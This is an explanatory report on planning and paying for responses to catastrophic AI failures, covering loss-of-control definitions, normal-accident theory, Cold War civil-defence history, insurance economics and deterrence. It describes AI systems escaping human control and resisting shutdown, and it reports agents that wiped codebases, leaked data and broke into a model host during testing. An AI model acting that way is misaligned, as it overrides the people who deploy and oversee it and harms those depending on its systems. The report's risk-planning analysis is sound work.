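# Emergency planning for catastrophic AI failures, and how to justify paying for it

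## What preparedness can and cannot do about a catastrophic AI failure

Emergency preparedness is the work that governments, companies and households do before a disaster so that they can respond and recover. Cities keep fire brigades, hospitals keep generators, and health ministries keep vaccines for epidemics that may never come. Researchers have recently begun to ask what the equivalent would be for a catastrophic AI failure, in which AI systems do harm on a national or global scale through malfunction, misuse or escape from human control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found that the most directly relevant work had appeared within the past year, and that the wider literature dealt almost entirely with prevention and with alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

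### The vocabulary of disaster planning

Disaster managers already have terms for this work. The UN General Assembly adopted a standard set in February 2017, according to *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, the glossary of the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR). A fire in an office building shows how the main terms differ.

Prevention is anything that lowers the chance of a fire, such as sound wiring or a ban on smoking in the stockroom. The UN defines it as "activities and measures to avoid existing and new disaster risks", and SADC's *key concepts* repeats that wording for southern Africa. Response is what people do while the building burns. Someone pulls the alarm, the staff leave by the stairs, and the fire brigade arrives. Recovery begins when the fire is out. The owner rebuilds, and the firm rents other rooms and restores its records from copies. Resilience is the ability of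 the building and the firm to keep working through the fire, or to come back after it. A second office across town adds to it, as do fire doors that hold the flames to one floor.

Preparedness is what people arrange in advance to deal with a disaster, such as drills, hydrants, off-site backups and lists of who phones whom. The UN definition, in PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z*, covers the knowledge and capacities to "anticipate, respond to and recover from" a disaster, but does not include prevention.

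Prevention and response overlap in practice. A sprinkler, for example, responds to a small fire and so prevents a large one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, divides resilience to AI risks into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. It defines resisting to include measures that make the shock less likely, which a fire officer would call prevention. It also reports that there is little concrete evidence on how well any of these measures works for AI. A few, such as the protocols that companies follow after a cyberattack, are fairly mature, but most are untested.

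### What loss of control means

Much of the planning literature is about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define this as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, which can do a wide variety of tasks, "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

In the extremely costly case, people still have a response that works, but it may do terrible harm because they might have to cut off data centres, networks or even the electricity that hospitals also depend on. In the impossible case, no response works, though this need not mean extinction. Gruetzemacher points out that people might live on in a dystopia, or at the margins of a world they no longer run, with no way to reverse it.

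The definition is deliberately narrow. Bengio and colleagues exclude everyday cases in which an AI system does something its developer did not want. They also set aside a slow, passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for important decisions until they have given up control without any system taking it. The severe cases they analyse require systems that can undermine human control, a propensity in those systems to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity.

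Definitions of loss of control vary, which changes what a plan has to handle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which leaves it unclear whether cases count when regaining control is costly but possible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions across the AI literature and found no common one. One of these, from a US bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which might cover a badly configured customer-service bot. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it, a case that planners would miss if they watched only for a rogue AI.

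Nobody knows how likely a catastrophic AI failure is. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch problems in time. In February 2026, they judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Planners should not treat that judgement as up to date, because it predates July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

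### Ordinary, recoverable and unrecoverable failures

A planner needs the definition to sort failures by what people can still do once one has begun. People can stop and repair an ordinary failure by normal means. After a recoverable failure, they can regain control and rebuild, even if the losses are extreme. After an unrecoverable failure, nobody can regain control, or nobody is left to rebuild.

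| Kind of failure | Example | Preparedness that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | An AI agent deletes a company's code | Backups, an off switch, a manual way of working, insurance |
| Recoverable at extreme cost | AI systems spread across many data centres, and people regain control only by shutting down much of the network | Early detection, legal authority to order a shutdown, reserves of food, medicine and power, plans for restoring services |
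| Unrecoverable | People survive but can never again switch off the systems that run their infrastructure, or nobody survives | Nothing afterwards; beforehand, prevention and anything that keeps the failure in the recoverable class |

Stix and colleagues arrived at a similar scale by reviewing 130 works and extracting 12 concrete scenarios. They placed each scenario by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Using economic impact as a proxy for both, they saw three bands. "Deviation" causes less economic damage than US agencies require to count something as a national event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and they equate it with human extinction. That last band is narrower than the unrecoverable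 class in the table, because a world in which people survive but have lost control for good has no obvious place on their scale. They also warn against treating the boundaries as exact, which is fair given that the boundaries are based on 12 scenarios.

The value of a response plan depends on the difference between the last two rows of the table. What people do after the failure starts is what justifies the plan's cost, so if nothing they do can restore control, even a good plan changes nothing. Gruetzemacher likewise concludes that the impossible scenarios require no plan for response or recovery.

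A little algebra shows where the exception lies. Let *p* be the chance in a given year that AI systems escape control, and *q* the chance that such an escape proves unrecoverable. Let *R* be the loss from a recoverable failure and *U* the loss from an unrecoverable one. Then

expected yearly loss = *p* × [(1 − *q*) × *R* + *q* × *U*].

Prevention lowers *p*, while response, recovery and resilience lower *R*. Nobody can reduce *U* once an unrecoverable failure has happened, but preparation can lower *q*, the chance that a failure is unrecoverable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 1 in 100 a year and *q* is 1 in 5, so the chance of an unrecoverable failure is 1 in 500 a year. If faster detection and shutdown cut *q* to 1 in 10, that chance falls to 1 in 1,000, the same reduction as halving *p*.

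Gruetzemacher gives three reasons to think that *q* can change. First, a capable system that has just escaped may still depend on computers that people can identify, and only later build up copies elsewhere. Whether the failure ends up as costly or as impossible then depends on what people do in that interval. Second, engineers can close off routes to permanent control in advance, for example by keeping a physical shutdown for power stations in human hands. Third, officials who know that the population has food and medicine for a long outage are more likely to order the shutdown while it can still work, so preparing for the aftermath also makes a successful shutdown more likely.

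These arguments rest on reasoning about scenarios. Gruetzemacher offers a framework but does not measure how much any intervention would change the odds. People who believe that nobody could stop a superintelligent system in effect set *q* to one for such a system, so they see prevention as the only way to reduce the risk.

### Other emergencies that a plan must cover

The same plan should also cover three other kinds of AI emergency, even though people may keep control of every individual system in each.

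- In an AI-enabled cyberattack, criminals or a hostile state use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in software, possibly the software that runs a power grid or a hospital.
- In an AI-enabled biological attack, someone uses AI's help to make or spread a pathogen, and the emergency becomes an epidemic that goes on whether or not anyone switches off the AI.
- When many AI systems fail together, they may share a flaw or set each other off faster than people can intervene, in the way that automated trading has produced sudden market crashes.

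Existing practice covers much of what is needed to prepare for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Bengio and colleagues list divided networks and offline backups against cyberattack, and contact tracing, quarantine and medical stockpiles against biological attack. Planners have less existing practice to draw on when AI agents fail in combination, and in February Bengio and colleagues described the empirical evidence on how this happens as limited.

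### Why planners assume that prevention will sometimes fail

A finance ministry might reasonably reply that the money would do more good if spent on prevention. Planners usually answer with an argument from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* is about accidents in high-risk technologies. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, quotes the argument at length and applies it to AI.

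Perrow argues that in any installation with a great many components, including procedures and operators as well as parts, two or more will sooner or later fail together and interact in a way that no designer imagined. In his example, the combination starts a fire and also silences the fire alarm. The people on duty cannot work out what is happening, so they do not know what to do. The designers later add another alarm and a fire suppressor, but these can interact with the rest of the system in new ways. Perrow calls this property interactive complexity and attributes it to the system as a whole rather than to any single part or careless operator.

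Disasters require tight coupling as well as complexity. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and nobody can turn them off or isolate the part that failed. A disturbance then spreads before anyone understands it, and the operators' attempts to help may make it worse. A university is complex, but its mishaps stay small because it has slack, spare time and other ways to get things done. Perrow holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however good the safety devices are. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, and does not claim that they are frequent.

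Jackson argues that AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, fit this description well. Firms are putting them into networks and infrastructure that were already complex, the agents act at machine speed, and the world is more interconnected than it was when Perrow wrote. Jackson adds that with AI, the surprise may not need two simultaneous faults. A single agent, following instructions that seemed clear in a setting people thought they understood, can do something unexpected and cause failures elsewhere. He cites reports of agents that wiped company codebases and leaked sensitive information, and a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI claimed to have a mature way of governing autonomous agents. He concludes that prevention "alone is not enough".

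The argument gives no accident rate, so a government cannot use it to judge whether to expect a serious accident every year or every century. Jackson also deliberately sets extreme scenarios aside. His "normal AI accidents" are damaging events below the level of a national catastrophe, and his case for resilience rests on their number and their spread from firm to firm. Extending the argument to catastrophic failure requires a further premise, either that some accident spreads through shared infrastructure without limit or that an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, which Perrow's power plants never did.

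Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study by Stix and colleagues, gives a shorter argument that does cover the severe cases. If some AI systems have enough access and capability to cause a loss of control, preventing one forever would require those systems to run for their whole service lives without a single malfunction that would trigger one. Relying on that would mean ruling out every unknown failure in advance, and Apollo Research believes no complex technology has met that standard. Solving alignment would not be enough, because ordinary malfunctions would still be possible. However, the argument does not rule out that the risk, though never zero, is small enough to matter little for centuries.

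The main objection to Perrow is that good organisation can make such accidents very rare, even though the technology makes them possible. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found complex, tightly coupled operations with remarkably few disasters. They credited constant training, overlapping checks, and a habit of reporting small errors before they grow. Jackson partly accepts this objection when he hopes that AI risks will fall as firms gain experience.

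For ordinary failures the objection is probably right, and it is a good reason to spend on management before spending on emergency plans. It applies less well to catastrophic failures. A carrier has one chain of command and a crew that knows its machinery, whereas many firms deploy AI, and Jackson warns that each may hold back on safety because an accident at a careless firm could harm it anyway. Bengio and colleagues find that no current technique makes AI systems as reliable as critical uses require. Learning from error also requires people to survive the error, so it offers little protection against an unrecoverable failure. Carrier crews take care to prevent fires but still drill at putting them out, because even a very low accident rate leaves some accidents that need a response.

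## Justifying the spending as insurance

A government that accepts that some accidents will need a response must still decide how much to spend on preparing for one. Politicians have often justified this spending by calling it insurance. The clearest case is the fallout shelter programme that President John F. Kennedy proposed to Congress on 25 May 1961. Fallout is the radioactive dust that drifts downwind from a nuclear explosion, and a fallout shelter is any space surrounded by enough concrete or earth to block most of the radiation.

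### Kennedy's fallout shelters

Kennedy first told Congress that shelters would not be cheap, could not guarantee protection against blast, and could not deter an attack. He said that only the power to destroy the attacker in return could deter an attack, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961). He argued that the United States did not need shelters for deterrence if it had that power, and that shelters would not replace the power if the country lacked it.

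Kennedy's *Special Message to Congress* (1961) argued for shelters in case deterrence failed. Deterrence "assumes rational calculations by rational men", he said, but history included many irrational attacks, miscalculations and accidental wars. He called shelters "insurance we trust will never be needed", but said the country would never forgive itself for going without them if the catastrophe came. This argument doesn't require an estimate of how likely war is.

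He asked for $207.6 million for the Defense Department's civil defence work in fiscal 1962, of which $169.3 million was for shelters. The government would build very little. Engineers would search existing buildings for an estimated 50 million spaces with adequate shielding, mark them with signs, and stock them with five days of basic rations and two weeks of water, at a quart per person per day. The survey would cost $93 million and the stocking $98.8 million over two years, or a little under $4 a space in total.

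That would shelter about a quarter of the population. In his October *Letter to the Members of the Committee on Civil Defense* (Kennedy 1961), the president gave state governors a much larger goal, fallout protection for every American. Households were to provide some of the additional shelter. His letter in Life magazine, *How You Can Survive Fallout* (Kennedy 1961), introduced an issue with instructions for building a shelter at home.

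Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told the House committee that the shelter programme would save at least 10 to 15 million lives in a nuclear attack. The committee wanted more shelters, but it called this arithmetic "extremely loose". In the hypothetical attack McNamara cited, 50 million Americans died, three-quarters of them from blast, heat and the first burst of radiation. Fallout killed perhaps 12 or 13 million. McNamara was therefore claiming that the programme would save most of the people fallout would kill, and the top of his range was higher than the total number of fallout deaths.

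The committee added that many people would run to a basement anyway, so the programme's benefit was only the extra lives that better spaces and signs would save. Similarly, firms will keep some backups and unplug some machines without a national plan for AI failures, so the plan's value is what it adds to those measures.

### What Congress paid for

Congress approved the full $207.6 million. *American Civil Defense 1945-1984* (Blanchard, 1985), a history written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), notes that Congress had not granted a civil defence request in full since the Second World War. A confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin helped the request succeed. The figures below, from Yoshpe's *Our Missing Shield* (1981), another history written for FEMA, show how unusual that year was.

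| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Granted ($ million) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 403.0 | 31.8 | A new agency could not say how many lives its shelters would save |
| 1962 | 207.6 | 207.6 | Kennedy's message and the Berlin crisis |
| 1963 | 695.0 | 113.0, plus 15.0 later | The crisis had passed, and no law yet authorised shelter subsidies |
| 1964 | 346.9 | 111.6 | The House backed the subsidies, but its appropriations subcommittee refused the money |
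| 1965 | 358.0 | 105.2 | A Senate subcommittee shelved the subsidy bill |
| 1969 | 77.3 | 60.5 | The government had stopped asking for subsidies |

By November 1963 the survey's engineers had located 110 million shelter spaces, more than twice the number expected. Building owners had approved 70 million of them for use, but the government had stocked only 14 million. By mid-1967, Yoshpe reports, the supplies in place could have sustained 47.1 million people for two weeks. Many of the spaces were in city centres, where workers could reach them by day but suburban residents could not at night.

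To fill the gaps, the Kennedy administration proposed paying schools, hospitals and similar institutions up to $25 for each new space. The House passed the bill in 1963, but Senator Henry Jackson deferred it in March 1964 after President Lyndon Johnson's White House failed to confirm that it wanted the programme. Steuart Pittman, who ran civil defence at the Pentagon, blamed the executive rather than Congress, although Representative Albert Thomas, who controlled the funding in the House, had said, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period." Under President Richard Nixon, the government stopped stocking shelters. Annual appropriations, in 1977 dollars, fell from $580 million in fiscal 1962 to $80 million in 1980.

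Blanchard makes the most useful criticism of the insurance argument, that it could not determine how much to spend. Officials used it to defend Kennedy's large programme and then the much smaller ones of the 1970s. In 1961 it could have justified either $4 a space for existing basements or the $50 to $100 a person, about $20 billion in all, that the House committee wanted to spend on underground shelters.

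A premium can also be too small to be worth paying. Project Harbor, a study by scientists the National Academy of Sciences convened in 1963, judged that the official programme was close to the minimum below which a national effort might not be worthwhile.

Vague cost estimates also did lasting damage. The first civil defence director, Millard Caldwell, once guessed that complete protection would cost $300 billion. His agency never meant to ask for that sum, but opponents in Congress treated it as the price of a merely adequate system and argued that spending a few million was pointless. Anyone asking for money to prepare for AI failures should expect similar treatment unless they state what each sum would buy.

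### Insurance that pays no money

The House committee opened its report by warning the public about useless goods that salesmen were offering as civil defence, including insurance policies. An insurance payment is little help to a family in the path of fallout. Kennedy's analogy is weakest here, because a shelter reduces the loss itself, while an ordinary policy pays money afterwards.

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways of dealing with risk in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Market insurance moves money from years without a disaster to the year with one. Self-insurance reduces the size of the loss, and self-protection reduces its probability. Shelters and most plans for response and recovery after an AI failure are self-insurance, while prevention is self-protection.

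In an example with invented figures, a household has $400,000 in wealth, including a $300,000 house with a 1 in 100 chance of burning down each year.

| What the household buys | Yearly cost | Chance of fire | Its loss if there is a fire | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 1 in 100 | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| A fire policy (market insurance) | $3,600 | 1 in 100 | $0 | $0 |
| Sprinklers (self-insurance) | $1,500 | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
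| New wiring (self-protection) | $1,500 | 1 in 300 | $300,000 | $1,000 |

The policy costs $600 a year more than the average loss it covers, so a household that cared only about averages would refuse it. But most people are risk-averse, which means that losing a dollar hurts them more when they are poor than when they are rich. If each halving of its wealth hurts this household equally, which economists call logarithmic utility, it would pay up to about $5,500 a year for full cover. It would pay the amount above the $3,000 average loss to avoid the risk of losing three-quarters of everything it owns in a single year.

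Risk aversion also makes the sprinklers worth more to the household than the wiring. Each saves $2,000 a year on average, but the household would pay up to about $4,350 for the sprinklers and only about $3,650 for the wiring. The sprinklers help in the year when the family is poorest. If a rewired house does burn, the family loses as much as before and has paid for the wiring too. Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt proved in 1985 that a more risk-averse person always spends more on self-insurance, such as sprinklers, but may spend more or less on self-protection, such as rewiring. So where a failure is recoverable, the insurance argument supports preparedness more directly than it supports prevention.

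Governments have less reason than households to be risk-averse about moderate losses. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed in 1970 that when a state spreads a loss over millions of taxpayers, each bears so little that the state can value the risk at close to the expected loss. If an AI agent wiped one ministry's records, the loss would be of this kind, and paying far more than the expected loss to avoid it would be hard to defend. The reasoning doesn't hold when the loss is a large share of national income, because then all taxpayers lose a lot at the same time.

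Risk aversion cannot justify a measure that saves nobody. If the sprinklers fail in every fire, the household pays $1,500 a year and still loses the house, and the expense hurts most in the year of the fire. Critics of civil defence made a similar argument against shelters, saying that no one would survive a nuclear war or that the survivors would envy the dead. The House Committee on Government Operations replied that these critics assumed the worst conceivable attack, with every target hit. It quoted Herman Kahn, a strategist who testified at its hearings: "It is better to have 20 million dead than 40 million dead."

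Kahn's comparison is correct, but it supports shelters only where they would change the number of deaths. They might save most of the people in a town far downwind, but would make almost no difference in a city that was hit directly. The value of AI preparedness also varies between scenarios. Stored food is insurance if a government has to shut down networks for a month to regain control, but it helps little in an unrecoverable failure. A planner should therefore multiply the benefit of each measure by the share of failures in which it would work, rather than assume it would work in all of them.

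### Why private insurers cannot carry the largest losses

Market insurance can work for ordinary AI failures, and it would spare taxpayers some of this expense. An insurer stays solvent by pooling many independent risks. Suppose 10,000 firms each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of a $1 million claim in a year. The insurer expects about 100 claims, and more than 140 would be very rare. If it charges each firm $14,000, it collects $140 million, enough to cover the claims in almost any year.

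Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same AI model and that the only danger is a flaw in it. Each firm still has a 1 in 100 chance of a claim, and the average yearly cost is still $100 million. But all the firms claim in the same year, which happens on average once in 100 years. The insurer then owes $10 billion and has collected $140 million. Selling more policies increases the shortfall, since every new customer would claim in that year too.

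Insurers also lack the records they would need to set a price. Fire insurers have long records of past fires, but no one has claims data for a catastrophic AI failure, and data on older models may be a poor guide to new ones. Even if a policy is priced correctly, the insurer can pay out no more than its assets and its reinsurance (the cover that insurers buy from one another), so a loss large enough to bankrupt it would leave victims with claims it could not fully pay.

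The market's behaviour in 2025 and early 2026 fits this account. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

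Other firms were selling cover for smaller, more isolated losses. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy for companies whose AI tools perform badly, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information. Insurers were much more willing to cover one firm's mistake than a failure that affected all their policyholders at once.

Governments have stepped in before when private insurance was not enough. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance possible for nuclear power. Reactor operators buy a first layer of private cover, and if the damages from an accident exceed it, every operator in the country must contribute to a second. The law limits the industry's liability to the total of the two layers, roughly $16 billion, and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any damages beyond that.

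Terrorism insurance has a similar history. Reinsurers withdrew from the market after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 restored cover by requiring insurers to offer it and having the federal government share the largest losses. The scheme is also capped, at $100 billion a year.

These laws show that a state can revive an insurance market by covering the largest losses, but they are a weaker guide to a catastrophic AI failure. A state backstop depends on taxpayers outside the disaster who can pay for those inside it, and a failure that stopped banking and electricity across a country would leave few people outside. If power is out for weeks and nobody has stored food or spare transformers, compensation also cannot produce them in time. As losses grow, market insurance becomes less useful and self-insurance, such as these stockpiles, becomes more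 important. The absence of private cover for the worst AI failures is therefore not evidence that preparing for them isn't worth the money.

### Whether a plan for failure makes people careless

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when protected from the consequences. An AI developer might release a dangerous system sooner because the government has a plan to shut it down, or the government might allow the release for the same reason.

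Civil defence faced this objection alongside the opposite complaint that shelters were useless. The House Committee on Government Operations described critics who feared that shelters would be "too effective", or would look effective enough to convince people that nuclear war was manageable, and some of these critics thought that military men might then start one. When Representative Edward Hébert held hearings on shelter subsidies in 1963, his committee's counsel listed every objection he could find. Yoshpe records that the list included the fear that shelters would make nuclear war seem acceptable and draw effort away from the search for peace. Hébert had expected to kill the programme, but after hearing 108 witnesses his subcommittee supported it. Its support does not show whether shelters would have made leaders more reckless.

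Spending less on prevention can be sensible when the loss really is smaller. In the household example, new wiring cost $1,500 a year and saved $2,000 on average before the household had sprinklers. Once sprinklers have cut the loss from a fire to $100,000, the same wiring saves only about $670 a year, so the household drops it. Fires are then three times as likely as they would have been with the wiring, but the household's total costs average $2,500 a year with sprinklers alone, against about $3,330 with both.

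Insurance can tempt homeowners to be less careful about fire, which harms neighbors who had no say if the fire spreads. Most of the loss from a catastrophic AI failure would likewise fall on people other than the developer. A developer that could lose at most its own company already ignores nearly all of the damage it might do to a country. A national response plan that halves the damage may not change that developer's incentives much, because the company could go bankrupt either way. Governments are more exposed to the temptation to take less care, because officials expect to be blamed for a disaster and a plan that exists mainly on paper could make them feel safer than they are.

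Research in other fields finds moral hazard in some settings and little of it in others. In the 1970s RAND randomly assigned American families to different health insurance plans. Families who paid most of their own bills, up to a yearly limit, spent roughly 30 per cent less on care than families who paid nothing. This is strong evidence that people use more medical care when someone else pays, though it bears less on whether insurance makes them careless about their health.

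Banking is closer to the AI case, because a failing bank harms people outside it. In a 2002 study of 61 countries, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found that explicit deposit insurance, which promises savers their money back if a bank fails, was associated with more banking crises. The link was stronger where institutions were weak. Countries do not adopt deposit insurance at random, so this is weaker evidence than RAND's experiment.

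In car safety, by contrast, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belts reduced deaths, and they found no significant sign that seat-belt laws had made drivers more reckless. A driver wearing a belt still has a great deal to lose in a crash. Cohen and Einav were testing Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers respond to safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that this had cancelled the benefit of US safety rules.

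These studies suggest that moral hazard is most serious when someone else pays and nobody checks. Nobody has yet tested how AI companies would respond to a national emergency plan, but the studies suggest that the danger depends on how a government pays for the plan and what it asks in return. That is a reason to design the plan carefully rather than go without one.

One remedy is to fund the government's response capability with a levy on developers of the most capable systems, since they create the risk. The levy could be higher for developers with weaker safeguards. Price-Anderson's second layer has the further advantage of giving each reactor operator a reason to care how its competitors behave, because it may have to pay for an accident at one of their plants. AI firms have no such arrangement, which partly explains Jackson's worry about careless rivals.

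Liability alone cannot make developers bear the full cost of the largest disasters, since a bankrupt company cannot pay any more. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts could award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct might have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. The developer would then bear some of the cost while it could still pay. The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first and on judges being able to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen, and both are uncertain.

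The other remedy is to attach safety conditions to the insurance. Ehrlich and Becker showed that market insurance can encourage self-protection if the premium falls when the buyer takes more care, so the insurer must be able to observe that care. After 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler company built its business on inspecting the boilers it insured. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, is trying something similar by combining insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

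Insurers will inspect only for losses they would have to pay, and their liability for a catastrophe stops at the policy limit. The state is exposed to losses above that limit, so it has to set the conditions itself. For example, it could refuse to backstop a developer that has never shown in a drill that it can shut down its own systems.

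## Justifying the spending as deterrence

Governments can also defend a preparedness budget by arguing that it makes disaster less likely, because an enemy who expects a prepared victim may decide not to attack. This argument depends on more assumptions than the insurance argument, which takes the chance of disaster as given.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence means persuading people not to act by changing what they expect to happen if they do. Around 1960 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards, as when a nuclear power promises to destroy any country that attacks it. Deterrence by denial makes the attack less likely to succeed, or less rewarding if it does.

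An attacker who calculates will go ahead only if

*s* × *G* − *c* > *w*,

where *s* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain from success, *c* is the expected cost of trying (including any punishment), and *w* is what the attacker can expect without attacking.

In an invented example, a gang locks companies' files and demands a ransom. It has a 1 in 10 chance of collecting $1 million, spends $20,000 on each attack, and could make $50,000 doing something else. An attack is worth $80,000 on average, so the gang attacks. If companies keep good backups and half as many of them pay, an attack is worth only $30,000, and the gang is deterred through denial. Better policing could instead deter it through punishment, by raising its cost per attack, *c*, to $60,000.

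Preparedness can affect this calculation in two ways. An attacker has less to gain from a target that can survive and recover, which lowers *s* or *G*. A defender who can survive a war can also threaten one more believably, which raises *c*.

### The Cold War case for shelters as a deterrent

In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) wrote that he expected an all-out nuclear war to be a catastrophe, but a limited one, and thought that its limits might depend sharply on how a country had prepared. He rejected the common belief that such a war would annihilate both sides whatever anyone did. The study behind his article, RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958), argued that such preparations should be taken seriously because they might help the United States survive a war and give it more freedom of action in foreign policy and deterrence.

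Kahn developed the second reason in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States from deterring other extreme provocations, such as an invasion of Western Europe. American bombers and missiles deterred a direct attack. To deter the other provocations, the United States had to threaten nuclear war on its allies' behalf. Soviet leaders would doubt that threat if carrying it out meant losing most Americans, and shelters would make it more believable.

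Kennedy told Congress that shelters could not deter an attack and defended them only as insurance. The House Committee on Government Operations thought his justification too narrow, because it treated shelters as useful only in the most unlikely kind of war. The committee agreed that civil defence alone would not deter anyone. But General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had testified that it was part of the country's deterrent strength, though not the major part. The committee argued that shelters would make nuclear blackmail harder and the American promise to defend NATO more credible.

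The committee also worried about Soviet shelters. If the Soviet Union protected its people and the United States did not, American retaliation might do too little damage to frighten Soviet leaders. They would also choose when to attack, so they could evacuate their cities first. Leon Gouré, a RAND analyst, told the committee that Moscow had spent at least $3 billion on civil defence in a decade. The US federal government had spent $532 million in 11 years. The committee admitted that the evidence was fragmentary, and a New York Times correspondent had just reported from Moscow that he saw no outward signs of preparation.

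The committee disagreed with Kennedy partly about which kind of war to expect. Kennedy had stressed irrational attacks, miscalculation and accident. The committee called those dangers real but overstated. It thought the biggest danger was a deliberate attack by an opponent who had calculated the result, which is the only kind of opponent that shelters can deter.

### Could shelters provoke an attack?

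The committee also set out the case against its own view. Some critics feared that a shelter programme would make Soviet negotiators doubt American sincerity about arms control. Others feared that Soviet leaders would see it as American preparation for war and might strike first. In the formula, shelters lower the gain from attacking but may also lower *w*, because a country that expects to be attacked anyway has less to lose by starting the war.

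The committee replied that military strength is more likely to keep the peace than to cause war, and that measures to protect civilians do not look aggressive, least of all in a country that would never strike first. This reply is weak because the committee had just treated Soviet shelters as something that could make a Soviet attack more likely, and Soviet planners could reason the same way about American ones. The promise to NATO also weakens the reply, because it included the possible first use of nuclear weapons against an invasion, and whatever made that promise believable would also make an American first strike look more plausible. Kahn was more careful, acknowledging that such fear could be self-fulfilling and that civil defence could weaken deterrence in some situations.

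Critics also argued that the enemy would answer shelters with more weapons, which would lead to deeper shelters, and so on. Whether this happens depends largely on cost. If a dollar of extra warheads cancels more than a dollar of shelters, an enemy who cares enough will restore the threat and the defender will have wasted the money. McNamara made a similar point about missile defences in 1967, arguing that if the United States built a large system, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to add enough weapons to cancel it. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, turned the idea into a test for such defences by requiring that adding to them cost less than overcoming them.

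History suggests that both sides exaggerated, though it does not settle the dispute. The United States never built anything like the system Kahn wanted. By one estimate in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014), it had about 200,000 home shelters in 1965, or one for every 266 households. No Soviet attack came, so a large shelter programme was evidently not necessary for deterrence, although it might still have helped in a more serious crisis. The Soviet programme did not lead to war either. In 1978 American intelligence judged that it would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack, because they could not be sure how well it would work.

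### How many people would shelters have saved?

The deterrence argument depended on shelters working well enough to change an enemy's plans. In 1961 Time's *Civil Defense* gave figures that seemed to show they would, and described the ability to recover from an attack as a possible second deterrent, after the nuclear arsenal. Its figures look very different from the ones McNamara gave Congress that year.

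| Source | Assumed attack | Deaths without a shelter programme | Effect of shelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Thermonuclear attack on 150 cities, with 30 to 60 minutes' warning | 160 million | 85 million deaths with fallout shelters, 25 million with blast shelters as well |
| McNamara | Hypothetical attack from congressional hearings in 1959 | 50 million | 10 to 15 million lives saved, at least |
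| Other estimates noted by the House committee | Various | Not given | 5 to 35 million lives saved |

According to Time, fallout shelters would save 75 million people, at least five times as many as McNamara claimed. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about what would kill people in an attack. Time wrote that fallout would cause the great majority of deaths, while in McNamara's example most people died in the explosions, against which fallout shelters do little good.

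Estimates for single cities were just as sensitive to assumptions. For Time's *The Atom Facts of Attack*, military men guessed that the enemy would use two ten-megaton bombs on each of the largest cities. One such bomb would flatten brick houses within seven miles. The article put the dead at 79 per cent of Baltimore's population and 47 per cent of New York's. A planner who assumed one bomb, or a miss, would get different numbers. The House committee listed other assumptions that changed the totals, including the year of the attack, whether the enemy aimed at cities or military bases, and whether the bombs exploded in the air or near the ground.

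A worse problem for the deterrence argument is that each comparison keeps the attack the same while the shelters change. That is reasonable for a war that starts by accident tomorrow, but deterrence depends on how the enemy reacts, and an enemy with years of notice could build more bombs or choose other targets. Shelters also protect people but not buildings, as the committee pointed out, so Soviet planners who wanted to destroy American industry would have gained almost as much from attacking a country with shelters as one without.

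Before claiming that an AI preparedness programme deters anyone, a planner likewise has to say who would be deterred, what they want, and what they would do instead.

### Criminals and hostile states

The most familiar candidates for deterrence are people who would use AI to attack others. Hardening a target means making it more difficult to damage or quicker to repair, for example by dividing a network into sections or keeping backups offline. This reduces the damage from attacks, but whether it also reduces the number of attacks depends on the attackers' other options.

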